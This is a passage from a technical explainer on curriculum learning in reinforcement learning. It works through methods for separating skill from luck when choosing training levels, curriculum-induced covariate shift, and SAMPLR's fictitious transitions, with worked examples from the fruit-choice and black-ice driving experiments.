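They prove that the return of an episode is exactly the value of the starting state plus the discounted sum of skill and luck over all the steps. The temporal-difference error is the skill at a step plus γ times the luck, so a score based on these errors mixes the two. In the coin guess, both guesses are equally good, so skill is 0 and luck is +0.5 or −0.5. On the deterministic level that the student solves 10% of the time, luck is 0 and skill is +0.9 or −0.1. A version of PVL that used only the skill term would be 0 for the coin and the lottery, and 0.09 for the deterministic level.

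Separating skill from luck requires the average value of the states that could have followed. To estimate it, Pan and Schölkopf train an extra network that sorts the possible next states into a few types. If that network is inaccurate, some luck will count as skill. They use the split to help an agent learn from old data, not to choose levels, so its usefulness to a teacher is inferred from the formula. The split also depends on the value function's inputs. If they include the goal's position in a T-maze, a lucky turn counts as skill.

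### Replaying with fixed seeds

In a simulator, the program can measure these parts directly by controlling the random seeds. The obvious way is to fix the seed for the chance events, replay the level several times, and attribute any remaining variation to the student. Cloud and Laber describe the equivalent in a card game, where players play the same hand many times with the deck in the same order.

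Fixing the seed works for the lottery, which then pays every time or never. It fails for the student that guesses a coin at random. The coin lands the same way in every replay, but the student still wins half the time, so the whole variance of 0.25 looks like skill. Fixing the seed removes the variance due to chance alone but leaves the variance due to the interaction between chance and the student's guesses.

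The program should instead hold the student's choices fixed and redraw the chance events. It can do this by fixing the seed that the student uses to pick its actions. The student can still react to what it sees. The program then averages the outcomes for each seed and measures how much the averages differ. For the coin, "heads" and "tails" both average 0.5, so the score is 0.

These averages are also noisy. With n replays each, their variance is too high by the remaining variance divided by n. For the coin, this excess is 0.125 with two replays and 0.0625 with four, compared with a correct score of 0.09 for the deterministic level that the student solves 10% of the time. The program can estimate the excess and subtract it, but if it then sets negative results to zero, the scores are again too high on average. Replaying also takes many episodes. Twenty seeds for the student with four replays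 each make 80 episodes per level, or 400,000 for the 5,000 levels that SFL draws each time.

Seed replay needs a simulator that separates its sources of randomness. Even then, it will treat the T-maze as a test of pure skill unless redrawing the chance events also moves the goal.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Another approach is to train several networks on the same prediction task and see where they disagree. Suppose a lamp is on or off at random with equal odds. Five networks with little experience might predict probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 that it will be on, which have a variance of 0.04. With enough data they all predict 0.5 and the variance falls to 0, whereas TRACED's prediction error would stay high.

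In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) built a teacher called WAKER on this idea. It trains a *world model*, which predicts how an environment will change in response to actions, before anyone has decided what the task will be. Once someone supplies a reward, a student can learn the task by practising inside the model. WAKER estimates the model's error in each environment from the variance of the ensemble's average predictions. It chooses environments at random a fifth of the time, and otherwise gathers more data where the variance is high.

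The theory behind it links this error to regret. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of a student that does as well as possible inside the model is at most

4γ/(1 − γ)² × error

where the error is the average distance between the predicted and true odds of what happens next, under a policy that seeks out the model's mistakes. A perfect model of a coin has an error of 0 by this definition, so the quantity that WAKER tries to reduce has no irreducible part. The bound itself is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 39,600 and the largest possible return is 100, so the bound says nothing unless the error is below about 0.0025.

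Rigter and colleagues tested two versions in simulated robot tasks with camera images. One favours environments with the most disagreement, and the other favours those where disagreement is falling fastest. The table gives the average result on the worst 10 of 100 random environments for five of the 14 tasks.

| Task | Random choice | Most disagreement | Fastest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks (point robot) | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
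| Sort blocks (car) | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Walk on rough ground | 749 | 818 | 805 |
| Hop on rough ground | 279 | 342 | 301 |
| Stand on one leg on rough ground | 662 | 640 | 699 |

Both versions usually did better than random choice, and the version that favours the most disagreement did better than the other in 12 of the 14 tasks. The environments differed in size, the number and colours of blocks, and the shape of the ground, but not in how much depended on chance. The experiment therefore supports disagreement as a guide to what a model has yet to learn, but it did not test the deduction that disagreement resists noise.

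The method takes more computing because it trains an ensemble. Networks with the same design and data can also make the same wrong prediction, and the teacher will then neglect that environment. Disagreement also measures the model's uncertainty about the environment, whether or not it matters for the reward, so it can be low for a student that predicts exactly how a car responds to ice but still drives badly.

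### Subtracting the loss that will remain

If the teacher knew how often a fully trained student would fail a level, it could subtract that from the current student's failure rate. It could estimate this by training a reference student for a long time beforehand. If the reference student wins a share r of its attempts and the current student wins a share p, the score is r − p. This gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the coin, 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 for the lottery, and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the deterministic level. The same kind of subtraction would correct TRACED's prediction error for the flickering lamp.

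The score is only as good as the reference. If the student and the reference both solve a hard maze just 10% of the time, the maze scores 0, the same as a lottery. A teacher that uses this score will steer the student towards what the reference can do and away from everything else. PAIRED's comparison of its two students' average returns has the same weakness, though its antagonist keeps learning.

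A reference can also do too well if it trained on the same levels. If it memorised which coin goes with which layout, r is 1 and every coin guess gets a score of 0.5. The reference therefore has to train on different levels from the ones it helps score, or with new chance events each time.

### Dropping levels that stay the same

The last remedy needs no second student: the teacher can drop any level on which practice has made no difference, because the success rate on a coin guess stays the same however long the student practises. WAKER's second version is a mild form of this, since it favours environments where the error is still falling. Its slightly weaker results are only weak evidence against the idea, because ensemble disagreement already falls to zero on pure noise, which leaves little for the trend to correct.

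The teacher should track the success rate p rather than the learnability score p(1 − p). A student that improves from 45% to 55% is learning quickly, but the learnability score is 0.2475 at both success rates. A rule that dropped levels with a constant score would remove some of the most useful ones.

Measuring a trend in p takes many episodes. If the teacher makes two estimates of a success rate near 50% at different times, each from ten episodes, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The teacher would need about 200 episodes per estimate for an improvement of 10 percentage points to be twice the standard deviation. Using the size of the change without its sign is worse, because a coin guess would then show an average apparent change of about 0.18 with ten episodes per estimate. SFL also draws new levels for each buffer, so it has no history for them and would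 have to track groups of similar levels instead.

A success rate may also stay constant for reasons other than chance. The student may need to learn a skill elsewhere first, or its network may have become harder to train. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found signs of the second problem in Kinetix, including growing network weights and less varied internal representations. When they limited the size of the weights and changed how the network learns to predict returns, students solved more levels under PLR, SFL and ACCEL, with the same rules for choosing levels and the same amount of play. A teacher that permanently drops every level without progress could therefore drop levels that the student could still learn, so it would need to retry dropped levels from time to time.

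## How a curriculum teaches the wrong odds

A teacher that selects levels also changes how often the student meets each hidden fact. Suppose ice covers 5% of the bends where the road student will drive, but the teacher puts it on half of the bends in training. The camera can't show the ice, so the student has to rely on how often bends were icy in training, and it learns to slow down before every bend. On real roads, slowing down earns an average of 8, while holding its speed would earn 9.5.

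Jiang and colleagues described this problem in 2022 and called it *curriculum-induced covariate shift* (CICS). It is a mismatch between the levels a curriculum presents and the *ground-truth distribution*, the distribution of levels where the student will be used. Every curriculum creates some mismatch, because it presents some levels more often than they really occur. The mismatch does harm when it changes the odds of an aleatoric parameter, such as the ice, enough to change the best action.

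Regret stagnation wastes training on levels from which the student can learn nothing more, whereas the road student has learned the right way to drive when half the bends are icy. Its training returns are as high as they can be, so nobody would notice the problem from its training curve, and training on another million bends with the same odds would only reinforce the habit.

### The comparison with supervised learning

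In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that come with the right answers, *covariate shift* means that the mix of inputs differs between training and use. Suppose a program learns to judge from a photo whether a road is icy, and too many of its training photos were taken at night. It will probably be less accurate by day. But the right answer for any given photo has not changed, and a flexible enough program with enough daytime photos would still learn it.

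Selecting the photos by whether the road is icy, by contrast, teaches the program the wrong odds. Suppose a dark patch appears on 80% of icy bends and 20% of clear ones. If 5% of all bends are icy, a patch means a 17% chance of ice. In a training set where 40% are icy, the same patch means a 73% chance. The program learns the 73% figure, and more photos selected the same way won't correct it.

Harmful CICS is of this second kind. The shift in θ would be much like a change in the mix of inputs if the student could see all of θ. But the ice is not one of the student's inputs, so changing its odds changes what the inputs mean. Jiang and colleagues also describe CICS more generally as sample-selection bias. They leave supervised learning aside because curricula have generally made less difference there.

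### When the odds change the best action

To find out when a shift matters, Jiang and colleagues write the value of a policy π after a history τ as a sum over levels:

V(π | τ) = Σ_θ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ) V(π | τ, θ)

The sign ∝ means the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every policy, so the factor doesn't affect which policy is best. P(τ | θ) is how likely level θ is to produce this history, and V(π | τ, θ) is the policy's expected return from here on if the level is θ. The teacher controls only P(θ), how often each level comes up.

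If only one level, θ\*, could have produced the history, P(τ | θ) is zero for all the others, so the sum has a single term and the value is V(π | τ, θ\*). How often the teacher presents that level therefore doesn't change the value or the best action. This requires the curriculum and the ground truth to have the same *support*, meaning that the same levels can occur in both. If the teacher never presents a level, the student may do badly on it for lack of practice.

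If several levels fit the history, P(θ) affects how much each one counts, so changing P(θ) can change the best action. The change makes no difference if the same action is best in all of those levels. If the best actions differ, the change must still be large enough to make the student switch actions.

For a fact with two possible values, such as ice or no ice, a curriculum multiplies the odds by the same factor after every history. The odds of ice are 1 to 19 when the chance is 5% and 2 to 3 when it is 40%, which is about 12.7 times higher. Seeing a dark patch multiplies both odds by 4, giving the chances of 17% and 73% above, and seeing no patch divides both by 4, so the ratio between them stays the same.

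Slowing down is better when the chance of ice is above 20%. A student that trains with 40% ice therefore slows down after seeing a patch, although at the true odds it would earn slightly more by holding its speed (8.26 against 8). When it sees no patch, it estimates a 14% chance of ice and correctly holds its speed. The false odds lead to a mistake only where the evidence is too weak to outweigh them.

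### A wall, a patch of ice and a sign

A wall the student can see meets the condition for a harmless shift. Suppose a wall blocks the left corridor in half of all real mazes, and the teacher raises this to 90%. The student can see at the junction whether the corridor is open, so the change doesn't affect which turn is best in each case. Jiang and colleagues note that CICS does not arise in goal-conditioned training, where the student is given a different goal each time, because the student observes the goal.

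However, the wall is harmless only once the student can see it. Before reaching the junction, the student may have to choose which part of the maze to explore first, and it bases that choice on where the goal has usually been. A curriculum full of distant goals could teach it to walk past the nearby corners, even though every wall is visible from close up.

Invisible ice fails the condition at every bend, because the student must choose its speed before it can feel the road. It learns that a stretch is icy only by sliding, after it has chosen. If icy stretches tend to occur on the same days, the student may also learn something about the next bend from the slide.

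Other facts are hidden, but an agent can discover them with extra effort. Jiang and colleagues count a parameter as aleatoric when reducing the uncertainty takes a lot of effort, as well as when the environment is random. In the T-maze with a sign off to one side, the odds determine whether reading the sign is worthwhile. Reading it earns about 0.74 on average, and guessing the more likely side earns about 0.90 times the chance of being right, so guessing is better once that chance exceeds 82%.

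| Likelier side has the goal | Guess | Read the sign | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.74 | Read |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.74 | Guess |

A student trained on an even mix would read the sign in every maze. If 90% of real mazes have the goal on the left, it would lose about 0.07 per maze by doing this. A student trained on the 90/10 mix would skip the sign and lose more, about 0.29, in a setting with even odds. Once the student has read the sign, the odds no longer matter, but by then it has already taken the extra steps.

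### A clue that loses its meaning

A curriculum can also mislead a student without changing the odds of any hidden fact. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example based on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. At each step, a hidden factor makes the box yellow a quarter of the time and blue the rest. Pushing the box into the goal gives a reward of +10 when it is yellow and −10 when it is blue, and every other step gives −0.1. The student can see the colour, so it should push when the box is yellow.

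The researchers then let several curriculum programs, including Prioritized Level Replay, create easier tasks by fixing the colour. If a program fixes it to yellow, the hidden factor still varies and still determines the reward, so a push into the goal earns an average of

¼ × 10 − ¾ × 10 = −5

The student learns never to push, even when the box is next to the goal. In the experiments, students trained on these curricula failed to learn to push the yellow box to its destination in the original game.

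In the formula for V(π | τ), this curriculum leaves P(θ) alone and changes P(τ | θ), because a yellow box is now equally likely whatever the hidden factor is. A designer who matched only the odds of every hidden fact would miss the problem, because the odds of each clue given those facts also have to stay the same.

Li and colleagues derive a test for which variables a teacher can safely change. The teacher may change a variable if the change carries no information about later rewards beyond what the student's current observations and action already provide. They prove that the best decisions are then the same in the training task and the real one, in every situation that can arise in both. In the Sokoban game, the starting positions of the box and the student pass the test, but the colour of the box fails it. To apply the test, a designer needs a diagram of which variables influence which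 others, but doesn't need to know the probabilities.

Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for a change to be harmless, so the test can rule out harmless changes. For example, it would rule out any change to the amount of ice, even one from 5% to 10%, which would not affect whether the student should slow down.

### Apples and bananas

Jiang and colleagues tested CICS with *Stochastic Fruit Choice*, a game they built on the dungeon game NetHack. The student crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Each level has one correct fruit, but the student can't tell which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana and 0 for the wrong fruit.

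In the main experiment, the apple is correct with probability q = 0.7. A student that reaches the fruit and always eats the apple averages a reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. One that always eats the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is the better choice even though it is usually wrong. The two choices are equally good when 3q = 10(1 − q), which gives q = 10/13, or about 0.77.

The paper does not solve the regret game for these rewards, but the T-maze calculation carries over if the rooms and discounting are left out. Let b be the probability that the student eats the banana. On an apple level, the best policy gets 3 and the student averages 3(1 − b), so its regret is 3b. On a banana level, its regret is 10(1 − b). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

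3b = 10(1 − b), so b = 10/13

The minimax regret is therefore 30/13, or about 2.31. The student mixes the two fruits only if both give the same average reward on the levels it receives, so the teacher has to make the apple correct in 10/13 of them.

Under the true odds, this policy earns

(10/13) × 3.0 + (3/13) × 2.1 ≈ 2.79

That is about 0.21 less than always eating the banana. The student eats the apple nearly a quarter of the time because its training levels gave it no reason to prefer the banana.

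A real teacher may never settle at this equilibrium. If the student always eats the banana, only apple levels have any regret, so a teacher that has access to the exact regret will present apple levels. After enough of these, the student switches to apples. Banana levels then have a regret of 10, so the teacher switches to those. The two can keep switching in response to each other, and Jiang and colleagues expected Robust PLR to make the correct fruit oscillate in this way.

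### What happened in training

Reaching the fruit is the hard part of the game. To leave a room, the student has to kick down a locked door, which may take a random number of kicks. Kicking a wall by mistake reduces its health and can kill it, and the episode ends after 250 steps. A student that starts with eight rooms may almost never see a fruit, so it needs a curriculum that begins with fewer.

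Jiang and colleagues trained students for 200 million steps, with 10 runs for each method. Domain randomization, which used the true odds, plateaued at an average return of about 1.0. Robust PLR did worst, and the share of apple levels in its training varied widely over time. A third version used Robust PLR to choose the rooms but kept the apple correct 70% of the time. Its students solved levels with more rooms than the other students did, and whenever they finished a level they ate the banana. Students trained with the other two methods did not learn to do this consistently.

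Choosing the wrong fruit can explain only part of the failure. Since the student can't see which fruit is correct, it averages at least 2.1 on the levels where it reaches the fruit, whichever it prefers. An average below 1.0 means that Robust PLR's students reached the fruit less than half the time. They had mostly failed to learn the rooms and doors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rapid changes in the best fruit made learning harder in general. That is plausible, but it is a different kind of harm from the loss of 0.21 at equilibrium.

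It is also less clear that the regret game caused the swings, because the program scored levels by positive value loss instead of exact regret. If a student reaches the fruit, always eats the banana and correctly predicts an average return of 3, a banana level returns 7 more than predicted and gets a positive score, while an apple level returns less than predicted and gets 0. Exact regret ranks them the opposite way, with 0 for the banana level and 3 for the apple level. The experiment therefore shows that selecting levels by an estimated score can shift the odds a lot, but the cause may not be an ideal teacher and its student adapting to each other.

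The researchers repeated the experiment with the apple correct 50% and 30% of the time. They report that Robust PLR suffered less, and grounding helped less, the farther this probability, q, was from 10/13. Solving the game exactly gives the opposite result. The returns below are calculated for a student that always reaches the fruit.

| Apple correct | Always banana | Always apple | Minimax regret policy | Loss from minimax regret |
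|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.5 | 4.19 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 7.0 | 0.9 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

The loss in the last column is 3(10/13 − q), so it grows as apples become rarer. The minimax regret policy does not depend on q, so in every row it eats the apple nearly a quarter of the time, which loses more when the apple is usually the wrong choice.

Robust PLR does depend on q, because it fills its buffer from random draws at the true odds. For the apple to become the better choice, selection has to raise its share of the training levels above 10/13, or about 77%. If 70% of the draws are apple levels, selection only has to multiply the odds of an apple level by 1.4, compared with 3.3 if 50% are and 7.8 if 30% are. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their result, which is that a small shift near 10/13 is enough to flip the best choice.

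That explains why flips are more common near 10/13, but each flip also loses less reward there. At exactly 10/13, both fruits earn the same reward on average, so a flip loses nothing. Any harm at that point must come from disruption to learning the rest of the game, which again suggests that this disruption caused much of the damage in the experiment.

### Leaving the fruit to chance

The version that worked used *naive grounding*. Grounding means making the student's updates match the true odds of the aleatoric parameters. The naive way to do this is to take those parameters out of the teacher's control, as in the merged T-maze with a random goal. The teacher still chooses the number and arrangement of the rooms, but the program picks the correct fruit at random each time the student plays a level, with a 70% chance of the apple.

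The fresh draw is essential because Robust PLR already draws its new levels at the true odds, and the shift comes from the levels it keeps. Suppose the student that always eats the banana plays 1,000 new levels and finishes them all. About 300 of them are banana levels, and only those get a positive score. If the buffer has room for 300, it will contain no apple levels. With naive grounding, the buffer stores the rooms without the fruit, so this selection can't change the odds the student trains on.

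It can still make the scores misleading. A layout gets a high score if the student happens to play it when the banana is correct, and the program may then replay it too often. But the apple still has a 70% chance of being correct on each replay, so the student doesn't learn the wrong odds.

Naive grounding is enough in this game because the correct fruit affects nothing until the last bite. The student therefore has no special skill to practise for apple levels. More generally, according to Jiang and colleagues, the teacher loses nothing by giving up control of a hidden fact that does not affect what the student experiences before the final step. The teacher can put all its effort into the rooms, where the student does need a curriculum.

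Ice doesn't meet this condition, because it changes how the car moves mid-episode, and a driver has to learn to recover from a slide. If only 5% of bends are icy, a naively grounded student gets little practice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed a method that lets the teacher choose icier roads while correcting what the student learns from them.

A designer also has to be careful when the hidden fact is related to something the teacher controls. Suppose the apple is correct in 90% of eight-room levels and 50% of shorter ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The apple is still correct in 70% of levels overall, but if the program used 70% for every layout, the student would learn to eat the banana everywhere. In eight-room levels the banana earns 1.0, while the apple would earn 2.7. The program should draw the fruit using each layout's own odds. The overall share of apple levels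 will then change as the teacher selects longer or shorter levels, but this is harmless if the student can tell which kind of level it is in.

### Should a robust student care about the odds?

Someone who wants a minimax regret policy could reply that the student in the exact game has done nothing wrong. Savage's rule is meant to ignore the odds, and the definition of the equilibrium policy in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* doesn't include them. On this view, the student accepts earning 2.79 instead of 3.0 in order to lower its worst-case regret. Always eating the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels, while the mixed policy has an expected regret of 2.31 on either kind of level.

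Accepting a lower average return to limit the worst-case regret can be worthwhile. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that a designer must minimise the largest expected regret to prevent an agent from pursuing the wrong goal under all possible shifts in the distribution of levels. A designer with that aim can't rely on any particular odds, because the distribution could shift so that the apple is always correct. In the T-maze with the sign, the student that always reads it loses 0.07 per maze on average at 90/10 odds, but its regret is about 0.16 wherever the goal is, while a wrong guess has a regret of 0.90. That trade-off looks good for a designer who isn't confident about the 90%.

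The mixed policy makes less sense when the designer knows the odds, as in a game of dice or cards. Over 10,000 levels of the fruit game, it would earn about 2,100 less than always eating the banana, because it protects against odds that the designer knows to be false. Jiang and colleagues call the existing robustness guarantees "misleading", since a policy can satisfy them and still do poorly where people intend to use it.

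Minimax regret also doesn't maximize the student's worst-case return. Suppose an opponent knows the student's policy and chooses the correct fruit to keep the student's return low. Against the minimax regret policy, the opponent would always choose the apple, and the student would average only 0.69. A student that ate the banana 3/13 of the time would average 2.31 whichever fruit the opponent chose. The minimax regret policy eats the banana much more often because this limits the regret from missing a 10.

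The general UED framework also doesn't require a designer to use regret. Dennis and colleagues show that the framework can represent any rule for deciding under uncertainty that meets one basic requirement, and they know of no seriously considered rule that fails it. A designer who cares about average performance can use the true distribution of levels instead, and some curriculum research has this aim. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, evaluates the trained student by its performance on a target distribution of complex tasks.

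The two aims conflict much less over facts that the student can observe. Preparing for both two rooms and eight takes more training, but the student can do well in both. But with the hidden fruit, every increase in the chance of eating the banana lowers the return on apple levels. A designer who knows the odds of the fruit but not how many rooms to expect can therefore use regret to select the number of rooms and sample the fruit at its true odds, as naive grounding does.

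A road designer who wants a cautious student because a crash is much worse than a slow lap should give crashes a larger penalty rather than have the student overestimate the ice. If holding speed on ice earned −100 instead of 0, holding speed would average 4.5 on roads with 5% ice, compared with 8 for slowing down, so the student would learn to slow down even with the true odds. Exaggerating the ice would also make the student slow down in this case, but how cautious it became would depend on the mix of levels the teacher happened to choose.

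## Correcting the updates while keeping the curriculum

Naive grounding samples ice at its true rate, so the student seldom practises on it. In the driving experiment of Jiang and colleagues, each road has its own ice rate q, the probability that any given tile is icy. The true distribution of q is Beta(1, 15), which peaks at 0 and has a mean of 1/16. Only 3.5% of roads have an ice rate above 0.2, and about 1 in 2,100 has a rate above 0.4. A student that trains on these roads will hardly ever face consecutive slides.

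SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) lets the teacher favour icy roads and corrects the learning instead. The student drives on the teacher's road, so it gets into the situations it needs to practise. But the program calculates each update as if the road ahead followed the true odds, given everything that has happened so far. In symbols, the student maximises

Ū_D(π) = E_{τ∼D}[Ū(π | τ)]

where D is the distribution of histories in training, and Ū(π | τ) is the policy's expected return after history τ at the true odds. The teacher can change D, and with it the situations the student practises, but not the odds of what follows.

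In the road example, suppose the teacher puts ice on half the bends when the true figure is 5%. Ordinary training would teach the student to slow down. SAMPLR redraws the ice at 5% before each bend for the training update, so the student learns to hold its speed. Once the car is sliding on ice, SAMPLR leaves the ice in place. A student that holds its speed therefore practises recovering from a slide at half the bends instead of 5% of them.

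### A fictitious transition, step by step

Jiang and colleagues call the corrected step a *fictitious transition*. It works as follows:

1. The student has driven part of the teacher's road. Its history τ contains the images it has received and the actions it has taken.
2. The program calculates the posterior P̄(θ′ | τ), which gives the probability of each arrangement of ice, starting from the true odds and taking the history into account.
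3. The program draws one arrangement from the posterior and combines it with the car's current position and motion. The result is the fictitious state s′_t.
4. The student chooses an action a_t. It can't see ice, so s′_t looks the same to it as the real state.
5. The program applies a_t in s′_t, which produces a fictitious reward r′_t and a fictitious next state s′_{t+1}.
6. The program calculates the temporal-difference error from these values and uses it to update the student.
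7. The student's action also moves the car on the teacher's road, where the ice has not changed, and the history grows by one step.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the *belief model*:

B(s_t | τ) = Σ_θ′ P̄(s_t | τ, θ′) P̄(θ′ | τ)

The temporal-difference error has the usual form, with fictitious values in place of real ones:

δ_t = r′_t + γV(s′_{t+1}) − V(s′_t)

The paper and Jiang's thesis both print this formula without γ and with the two value terms swapped. This is presumably a mistake, because the printed version would penalize a step into a better state.

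Suppose the value network predicts a return of 9 before a bend and the student holds its speed, which earns 10 on a clear road and 0 on ice. Half of the teacher's roads are icy, so the error averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −4, and the student becomes less likely to hold its speed. If the ice is redrawn so that it appears 5% of the time, the average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5, and the student becomes more likely to hold its speed.

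The program combines errors from several steps by generalized advantage estimation, and the later errors come from histories further along the teacher's road. These later errors add noise but don't reintroduce the bias if the value function is correct for the true odds, because the fictitious error then averages zero after every history, whichever road produced it. While the value function's predictions are still wrong, the choice of road has some influence.

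### What twelve icy tiles reveal

The posterior is easy to calculate in the driving task because a Beta(α, β) distribution stays a Beta distribution as evidence comes in. The program adds 1 to α for each icy tile the car has visited and 1 to β for each clear one. The mean is α/(α + β). Suppose the teacher presents a road with an ice rate of 0.6, and the car meets ice at exactly that rate.

| Icy tiles among those visited | Posterior | Mean ice rate |
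|---|---|---|
| None visited yet | Beta(1, 15) | 0.06 |
| 12 of 20 | Beta(13, 23) | 0.36 |
| 60 of 100 | Beta(61, 55) | 0.53 |
| 120 of 200 | Beta(121, 95) | 0.56 |

After 20 tiles, 12 of them icy, the program draws an ice rate from Beta(13, 23) and lays ice on the unvisited tiles at that rate. The rate averages 0.36, far below the 0.6 on the teacher's road, but it is what a driver on real roads should expect. Very icy roads are so rare that 12 icy tiles in 20 more often come from a moderately icy road. As the car visits more tiles, the evidence outweighs the prior and the fictitious road becomes more like the teacher's.

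Reweighting would be a poor substitute for fictitious transitions. *Importance sampling*, an older way to correct biased training data, multiplies the effect of each episode by its true probability divided by its probability under the teacher. Jiang and colleagues mention a method called OFFER that uses this for a single environment setting. Using the same figures, if the teacher builds every road with an ice rate of 0.6, a given sequence of 12 icy and 8 clear tiles is about 1,800 times as likely under the teacher as under the true distribution. Weighting that episode by about 1/1,800 would correct the odds but cancel nearly all the effect of the extra practice. An update from a fictitious transition keeps its full weight, because the transition corrects only the road ahead.

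### The origin in a card game

SAMPLR takes its fictitious transitions from a method for cooperative games, Off-Belief Learning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves and so develop private codes. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's hands but not their own, a hint that a card is green may come to mean that its holder should play it. A partner from another training run won't know the code.

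Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed policy, such as random play, while expecting good play from then on. If its partner hints that a card is green, the agent infers only that the card is green. To calculate an update, the program draws a possible hand from a belief model based on the fixed policy and simulates the next turns from there.

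Jiang and colleagues treat the teacher as a partner that makes a single move, choosing the level. A student can read too much into that move, just as a Hanabi player can read too much into a hint. If the teacher often chooses icy roads, the student learns to expect ice. SAMPLR makes the student interpret the road as if it came from the true distribution.

Hu and colleagues also considered a method without fictitious transitions, in which the agents would follow the fixed policy up to some point in the game, then switch to the new policy and learn from there. They rejected it because random play seldom reaches the positions that a good player reaches. Naive grounding has a similar drawback, because the slides a driver needs to practise seldom happen at the true odds.

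In Hanabi, the belief model was a neural network that learned to predict the hidden hand card by card. Agents that treated past actions as random scored an average of 20.92 out of 25 with copies of themselves and 20.85 with partners from other training runs. An earlier method, with a different network design, scored 23.97 with copies of itself but only 2.52 with partners from other runs. A learned belief model can therefore be accurate enough for off-belief learning to work in a game as complicated as Hanabi. The driving experiment used an exact belief model, so it did not test this.

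### What the optimality result covers

Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy which maximises Ū_D is optimal at the true odds after every history that occurs in training. This is because a policy can choose its action separately after each history, so it maximises the average by doing as well as possible after every one. The weight the teacher gives each history therefore makes no difference, as long as it isn't zero.

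Their second result concerns a property called *robust ε-Bayes optimality*. Let Ū_θ(π) be the average of Ū(π | τ) over the histories that policy π meets on level θ. A policy π̄ has the property if

Ū_θ(π̄) ≥ Ū_θ(π′) − ε for every level θ and every policy π′

Ordinary ε-Bayes optimality requires this only on average over the true distribution, Ū(π̄) ≥ Ū(π′) − ε, so it permits large losses in rare situations. A driver that falls 500 points short on 1 road in 2,100 loses about 0.24 points on average, well within an ε of 1. The robust version would also limit the loss to 1 point for the histories on those roads.

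It does not guarantee a good result on every level, because Ū_θ uses level θ only to produce the histories and evaluates what follows at the true odds. In the fruit game, always eating the banana is robustly Bayes optimal with ε = 0, even though the student gets nothing on levels where the apple is correct. Its regret there is 3, above the minimax regret of 2.31. Jiang and colleagues write that SAMPLR inherits Robust PLR's guarantee on worst-case regret, but this example shows that it can't do so for regret in the usual sense.

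The proof consists of one line. Let π\* be the student's policy and π̄\* the best policy at the true odds. Let D̂ be the distribution of histories that the student meets on the levels where its regret is highest. Then

Ū_θ(π̄\*) − Ū_θ(π\*) ≤ Ū_D̂(π̄\*) − Ū_D̂(π\*) ≤ ε

The right-hand inequality assumes that training has brought the student within ε of the best policy on the teacher's levels. The left-hand one assumes that the student's shortfall is no larger anywhere else than on those levels. This second assumption holds if the teacher measures regret against the best policy at the true odds, but it can fail if the teacher uses ordinary regret, which compares the student with a separate best policy for each level.

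T-mazes and ordinary mazes give a counterexample. Suppose each kind of T-maze is equally common in reality and the student turns at random. Its ordinary regret there is 1, the highest of any level, so D̂ contains only T-mazes. No policy can beat random turning at the true odds, so the shortfall on D̂ is 0. If the student has never practised ordinary mazes, its shortfall on them can be as high as 0.9. The left-hand inequality would then require 0.9 ≤ 0. The proof also omits a smaller difference: Ū_θ evaluates each policy on the histories that policy produces, while D̂ contains only the student's histories.

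The theorem is therefore best understood as a result about an ideal teacher that knows the student's true shortfall on every level. The SAMPLR program ranks levels by positive value loss (PVL), which is calculated from fictitious transitions and estimates a different quantity.

### The black-ice experiment

In the fruit game, the hidden fact affects only the last reward, so SAMPLR and naive grounding are the same method. Only the paper's driving task tests fictitious transitions in a setting where the two methods differ.

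Acceleration and braking do nothing on an icy tile, because its friction is zero, and the camera image doesn't show the ice. On a track with L tiles, the student receives a reward of 1000/L for each tile the car visits and loses 0.1 per step. Jiang and colleagues trained students for 5 million steps, with 10 runs for each of four methods: domain randomization, Robust PLR, Robust PLR with naive grounding, and SAMPLR. With naive grounding, the teacher could still choose the track's shape but not the ice.

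The experiment used a second simulator as the belief model. Before every step, the program copied the car's exact physical state into this simulator and redrew the ice on all unvisited tiles from the posterior. This made the belief model perfect, so the experiment measures how well the correction works without the errors of a learned model. It also made SAMPLR slower, with a run taking about 42 hours, compared with about 24 for any other method.

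The researchers then tested the students on the Formula 1 tracks, which are longer and more complex than the training roads. The table gives the mean return and standard error.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
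| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

At the true odds, SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well, so letting the teacher choose the ice did not make SAMPLR's students too cautious. Both beat Robust PLR by about 75 points, more than three times the standard error of the difference. Robust PLR also scored 38 points lower than domain randomization, but that gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of 31.

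SAMPLR's advantage appears on icier tracks. At 40% ice, it scored 120 points more than naive grounding and 100 more than domain randomization. At 60% and 80%, SAMPLR still scored highest, but every method did badly.

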